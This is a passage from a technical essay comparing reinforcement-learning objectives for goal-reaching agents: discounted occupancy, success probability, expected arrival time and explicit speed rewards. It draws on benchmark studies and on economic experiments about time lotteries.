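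Arora and colleagues solved the problem by adding a second critic trained on a reward of 1 for every step at which the satellite has the right position, orientation and speed. Breaking a rule does not reduce this reward. The new agent completed the task in 79.4% of episodes. Docking required holding the position for 100 consecutive steps, so a reward for time at the goal suited the task.

Neither study tests whether an agent trained on occupancy stays at the goal too long when only one visit is wanted. Benchmarks that score time at the goal could not show this, because they count every extra step there as success.

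### How a point goal rewards precision

When the goal is an exact point in a continuous space, occupancy is a probability density. Wang and colleagues, for example, define the reward as 1−γ times the density of reaching the goal at the next step. This creates another problem, because the density depends on how tightly the agent's arrivals cluster as well as on how often it arrives.

Suppose the agent arrives with probability q, and its final positions follow a normal distribution centred on the goal, with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. If all else is equal, its score is proportional to

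q / σ^d.

In three dimensions, halving the spread σ multiplies the score by 8. An agent that arrives 10% of the time with a spread of 1 centimetre therefore scores the same as one that arrives 80% of the time with a spread of 2 centimetres. If the designer accepts any position within 5 centimetres of the goal, the first agent succeeds 10% of the time and the second 72%.

The effect grows with the number of dimensions. Adding three velocity components to the goal, which would help stop a robot from lunging through it, raises the factor from 8 to 64. A goal region avoids the problem, because once nearly all arrivals fall inside it, greater precision adds almost nothing. But the agent can then arrive in different states within the region, so how it enters matters again.

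This trade-off follows from the definition of the density, but no one seems to have clearly demonstrated it in trained agents. A learned critic may weaken it, since a network that gives similar scores to nearby states cannot represent a very sharp peak. The usual evaluation metrics do not show whether the trade-off occurs, because they count all positions within a fixed distance of the goal as equally good. To test for it, researchers would have to compare agents trained on a point goal with agents trained on a region, measuring both how often they arrive and how widely their final positions spread.

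## Which objective designers want

Papers on goal-reaching agents seldom argue for one objective over another, but they always report how well the agent did. The usual score is the share of runs that reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. Some papers also report the time spent at the goal or the number of steps taken. Agents are usually trained on a discounted objective, whose deadline may be much shorter than the test's.

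### What the scores count

Bortkiewicz and colleagues report success rate and time near the goal over runs of up to 1,000 steps. Their contrastive agent trains on discounted occupancy with γ = 0.99, which sets an average deadline of 100 steps, a tenth of the maximum run length. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues use the same two scores and 1,000-step limit, but set γ to 0.999 for most tasks.

OGBench is a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data. As Dutenhefner and colleagues apply it, a run ends when the agent reaches the goal or hits the environment's time limit, and the score is the average success rate over five goals with 50 runs each. The score doesn't depend on how quickly the agent reaches the goal within the limit or whether it would stay there, although the agent trains on a discounted penalty for every step.

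| Study | Score | Training objective | Average deadline in training | Test limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bortkiewicz and colleagues | success rate, time near goal | discounted occupancy | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues | success rate, time at goal | discounted time until a stay of k steps | 1,000 steps (100 on hard arm tasks) | 1,000 steps |
| Dutenhefner and colleagues | success rate | discounted step penalty | 50 to 200 jumps of k steps | varies by environment |

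The three routes from the first section show how much the difference matters. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, then in a 1,000-step test it spends 961 steps there with Detour, an average of 956 with Coin flip and 896 with Sprint. This is the same order as by expected time, but with a failed run counted as about 1,000 steps instead of infinitely many. Success rate also puts Sprint last. Training at γ = 0.99 puts Sprint first and Detour last, while γ = 0.999 gives the same order as time at the goal.

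The gap can be much wider. Suppose one route always arrives at step 300, and another arrives at step 100 with probability 0.14 and otherwise never. At γ = 0.99, the second route scores slightly higher on the training objective, because arriving 200 steps later discounts the first route by a factor of 0.99^200, or about 0.134, which is less than 0.14. In the test, the first route succeeds 100% of the time and spends about 700 steps at the goal, while the second succeeds 14% of the time and spends an average of 126 steps there.

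Different deadlines can also distort comparisons between methods. In the maze that Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues made four times as long, the trip should take roughly 800 steps. An arrival that late has weight 0.45 at γ = 0.999 and 0.0003 at γ = 0.99. If the contrastive agent kept the benchmark's default of 0.99, some of survival learning's large lead in that maze may come from its longer deadline.

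In robot manipulation, methods for imitating human demonstrations largely ignore speed in both training and evaluation, as Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPEEDTUNING*. An operator controlling robot arms remotely with ALOHA, a widely used system, needs more than 22 seconds to put a velcro shoe on a foot, which takes a person under 5 seconds by hand. A robot that copies the operator perfectly is therefore slow, and its success rate does not show this.

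The usual score for reasoning models is accuracy within a maximum length, which is the probability of success by a deadline. Ayoub and colleagues also report average length, without which readers could not tell that their discounted models had improved.

### Time lotteries

Economists have studied a choice much like the one between Detour and Coin flip. In a time lottery, a person is certain to receive a prize but does not know when. Under expected discounted utility, the standard model of such choices, the lottery is worth E[β^T] times the value of the prize, where β is the person's discount factor and T is the time until the prize arrives. By Jensen's inequality, as before, anyone who fits this model must prefer a random date to a fixed date equal to its average.

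*Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) found that almost all the people in its experiment violated this prediction. According to an earlier working paper, *Time Lotteries* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018), about 200 people at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton school answered five questions, each with two options that paid the same prize at the same average date. One question offered a choice between $15 in 2 weeks and $15 in either 1 week (probability 0.75) or 5 weeks (probability 0.25). The experimenters paid each person for one answer picked at random from the whole session.

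| Result | Delays up to 12 weeks | Delays up to 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the less random date in the first question | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Chose the less random date, all questions | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| Always chose the more random date | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| Always chose the less random date | 12.4% | 3.3% |

The finding that almost everyone violates the theory is weaker than it sounds, because a person who tossed a coin at every question would have only a 3% chance of picking the more random date all five times. With short delays, the choices were close to an even split. The clear majority for the less random date when delays were long is better evidence. Under the theory, longer delays should have made random dates more attractive, but they made them less attractive.

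DeJarnette and colleagues measured discounting separately and found that 82% of their subjects had convex discount functions, which imply a preference for random dates. These subjects avoided random dates about as often as the rest, so an unusual kind of impatience does not explain the result. People who were more cautious in gambles over money also tended to be more cautious about random dates, which the standard model cannot explain.

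Other studies used imaginary prizes. Onay and Öncüler (2007), in *Intertemporal choice under timing risk*, ran three experiments and found that people generally disliked uncertain dates. Ikink, Roelofs and Figner (2023) cite two studies in which people preferred a certain wait of 6 months to even odds of waiting 1 or 11 months. DeJarnette and colleagues describe an older survey of business owners in which only about a third showed this aversion. Foraging animals tend to prefer the uncertain wait.

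*What the Future Holds and When* (Dai, Pachur and colleagues, 2019) reports that people tend to avoid the lottery when the long delay is the less likely one and choose it when the long delay is the more likely one. One explanation is that they give too much weight to the less likely delay.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether it matters how people learn the odds. Of 124 adults in Berlin, half read the probabilities and half drew samples from each option before choosing between prizes of €60, €300 or €1,500. Those who sampled chose the lottery more often than those who read the odds when the long delay was rare, and less often when the short delay was rare. This is partly because a small sample often misses a rare event.

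### What this means for machines

These experiments do not show that designers want agents to avoid uncertain arrival times. A person waiting for a single payment may want to plan around its date, but for a warehouse that sends out a robot thousands of times a week, it is mainly the average arrival time that matters, unless something else has to wait for each trip.

Discounting is also far stronger in machines than in people. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the random date in the $15 question is worth about as much as a guaranteed payment a quarter of an hour before the average date. A slight dislike of not knowing the date would outweigh that difference. At γ = 0.99, Coin flip averages 45 steps but is worth as much as a guaranteed arrival at 37.2, so discounting affects the agent's choice much more.

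Most importantly, the prize in a time lottery always arrives, so the evidence is relevant to the choice between Coin flip and Detour but not to whether a designer would accept Sprint's 10% risk of failure.

It does weaken one argument for discounting, namely that it imitates how people value time. DeJarnette and colleagues show what a model needs in order to allow a dislike of random dates while keeping the usual axioms of discounting and of expected utility. The person maximises the average of

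φ(β^t × u(x)),

where u(x) is the value of prize x and φ is an increasing function. The person dislikes random dates exactly when φ is more concave than the logarithm. For a goal worth 1, leaving φ out gives discounted arrival value, and choosing the logarithm itself gives expected time. Anything more concave penalises variable arrival times, but like the logarithm it gives minus infinity to a plan that may never arrive.

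This extra caution has another drawback. Suppose a robot has even odds of finishing a job worth 100 today or a job worth 10 next week. Most people would prefer this to even odds of finishing the small job today or the large one next week. DeJarnette and colleagues call this preference stochastic impatience. An agent that averages logarithms is indifferent, because both gambles add up to log 100 + log 10 minus the same penalty for delay. An agent with a more concave φ prefers the second gamble, where the large job comes late. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, in a very broad class of models, an agent that departs even once from the liking for random dates also violates stochastic impatience.

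### Matching the objective to the task

When a parcel's recipient leaves in a week, the right objective is success probability with a limit of seven days. Dai and colleagues give an average of 4.9 days for DHL deliveries between the United States and Germany, with 86.3% arriving within a week. A courier who always takes 6 days has a worse expected time but is better for this recipient, because the parcel always arrives before the deadline. This objective ignores everything after the limit, so an agent that has missed the deadline gains nothing by delivering the parcel, although the recipient may still want it.

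A rescue that must not fail should maximize the probability of success, with a generous time limit or none. Otsubo mentions a drone that has to find its targets quickly, save its battery and avoid dead ends. Success probability leaves out speed, and people waiting for rescue may not survive a long search. Suppose a person's chance of still being alive falls by 1% every minute. If the drone arrives after T minutes, the chance that it arrives in time is E[γ^T] with γ = 0.99. This is the discounted arrival value, so it is the correct objective in this case. If the danger grows over time, as in a flood, a constant γ no longer describes it.

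Occupancy is the natural choice for a robot that must hold a pose, since neither of the other objectives rewards staying there. But discounted occupancy gives early steps the most weight. A designer who needs an object held all day would choose a grip that takes 70 steps to set up and then never slips over one that takes hold at once and slips for good after 69 steps. At γ = 0.99, however, the grip that never slips scores 0.495 and the other scores 0.500.

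When a prover has a fixed compute budget and only one theorem to prove, the objective should be success probability. Suppose the Sprint strategy proves 90% of theorems in 5 steps and never proves the rest, while Detour proves every theorem in 40. For a single theorem and a budget of at least 40 steps, Detour is better. Now suppose the goal is to prove as many theorems as possible from a list of 2,000 in 10,000 steps. Sprint can try each one for 5 steps and prove about 1,800, while Detour proves only 250. Success probability for a single theorem favors Detour because it ignores the other theorems that could be proved with the steps Sprint saves. Expected time also favors Detour, even though Sprint is better for the list, because Sprint's expected time is infinite.

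### Stating the wish openly

The simplest explicit objective is a fixed deadline, with a reward of 1 for arriving within H steps and no discounting. Its main drawback is that the best action depends on the time left. An agent choosing among the three routes from the same state should take Detour with 50 steps left but Sprint with 30. The policy and the critic therefore need the remaining time as an input, and training has to cover many values of it.

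A fixed deadline does not make the agent consistently averse to random dates either. It prefers Detour to Coin flip with 50 steps left, but Coin flip to Detour with 30 left. The *Supplement to “Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience”* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) proves that every reward that shrinks with delay has a similar limitation when time is unlimited. A reward that penalised spread at every date would have to fall by at least as much at each step as at the one before, so it would eventually drop below zero.

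Another option is to put an explicit weight on speed. Yuan and colleagues start with a robot policy that imitates human demonstrations and train a second policy to choose how fast to carry out its movements. At each step the second policy receives

α × v^β + task reward,

where v is the speed, α sets how much speed matters and β sets how steeply the bonus rises. In one task the robot pulls a tea bag out of a cup by its swinging tag. The policy learned to run at twice the original speed while grasping the tag and at four times the speed while throwing the bag away. When pouring almonds, it cut the task from 500 steps to 200 and slowed down for the pour itself.

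The speed-up exceeded 2.4 times across tasks. Success on real robots was slightly lower. Yuan and colleagues think this may be because training stopped early. The designer has to tune α, β, the set of allowed speeds and how often the policy may change speed.

The bonus also needs careful design, because rewarding speed is not the same as penalizing time. If a movement has a fixed length and the episode ends when it is complete, doubling the speed at β = 1 doubles the bonus per step but halves the number of steps, so the undiscounted total stays the same. A larger β, or discounting, restores the incentive to hurry. A fixed penalty of c per step avoids this problem. If failed runs stop at step 5, Sprint beats Detour when c is above 1/350 of the value of success, which is the dead-end penalty D = 350 expressed in different units.

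A designer who cares mainly about reliability can set a limit on the failure probability, as Otsubo does, and minimise cost within it. This makes planning harder. If the average cost covers only successful runs, the planner has to add the cost so far to the state, which makes the number of states infinite. If it also includes the cost of failed runs up to the point where success becomes impossible, the planner only has to add a label for whether the task has failed.

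Because the exact limit is hard to work with, Otsubo also reintroduces discounting by replacing the failure probability with the discounted share of time spent away from the goal. For an agent that stays at the goal, this share equals 1 − E[γ^T], which is never smaller than the true failure probability, so a policy that passes also meets the exact limit. But a slow policy may be ruled out even if it never fails. With a limit of 10% and γ = 0.99, this happens to Detour, which scores 33%. It passes only if γ is above about 0.9974.

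Checking such a limit takes many runs. Yuan and colleagues used 20 test runs for each real-robot task, and a policy that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs in a row without a failure.

If the agent has to remain at the goal, the designer can count it as having arrived only if it stays for k steps. With this change, the humanoid learned to slow down before arriving. The requirement adds one parameter to tune and doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay after the k steps. The deadline is also unchanged, because the critic still discounts the time until the stay begins.

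### In defence of plain discounting

All of these alternatives add something to tune, estimate or feed into the network. Discounting needs only one parameter and keeps every value finite, even in a dead end. The best action depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no clock or record of past costs. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to head for the goal immediately, which success probability alone does not.

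When failures are rare on every sensible route, the choice of objective often makes little difference. At γ = 0.99, a one-percentage-point difference in success between two reliable routes matters about as much as one step. If the routes differ by dozens of steps and each route's time varies little, the discounted agent takes the faster one, as would an agent minimising time over successful runs. Many benchmark mazes fit this description. With γ = 0.999, the four-legged robots of Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues spent close to the maximum possible time at the goal, so discounting evidently did little to reduce their performance.

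A designer can also choose γ by deciding what trade is acceptable. Someone who would give up at most 1% of successes to save 100 steps should set γ to 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999. But values at such a high γ may be hard to learn. Dutenhefner and colleagues note that increasing γ to γ^(1/k) extends the deadline as much as treating k steps as one, but that it did not bring the same gains in earlier experiments.

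A practical compromise is to treat γ as a training setting and choose it by the score that matters. This extends the search for a safe γ that Ayoub and colleagues carried out for reasoning models. If the agent must arrive within 50 steps, a designer could train at 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 and test each agent against that limit. With accurate values, the agents trained at 0.99 and 0.995 would take Sprint and succeed 90% of the time, while the agent trained at 0.999 would take Detour and always succeed. The search requires extra training runs, and it can find only policies that are best for some value of γ. Coin flip, for instance, is not the best of the three routes at any γ, so a designer who wanted it would need a different objective.
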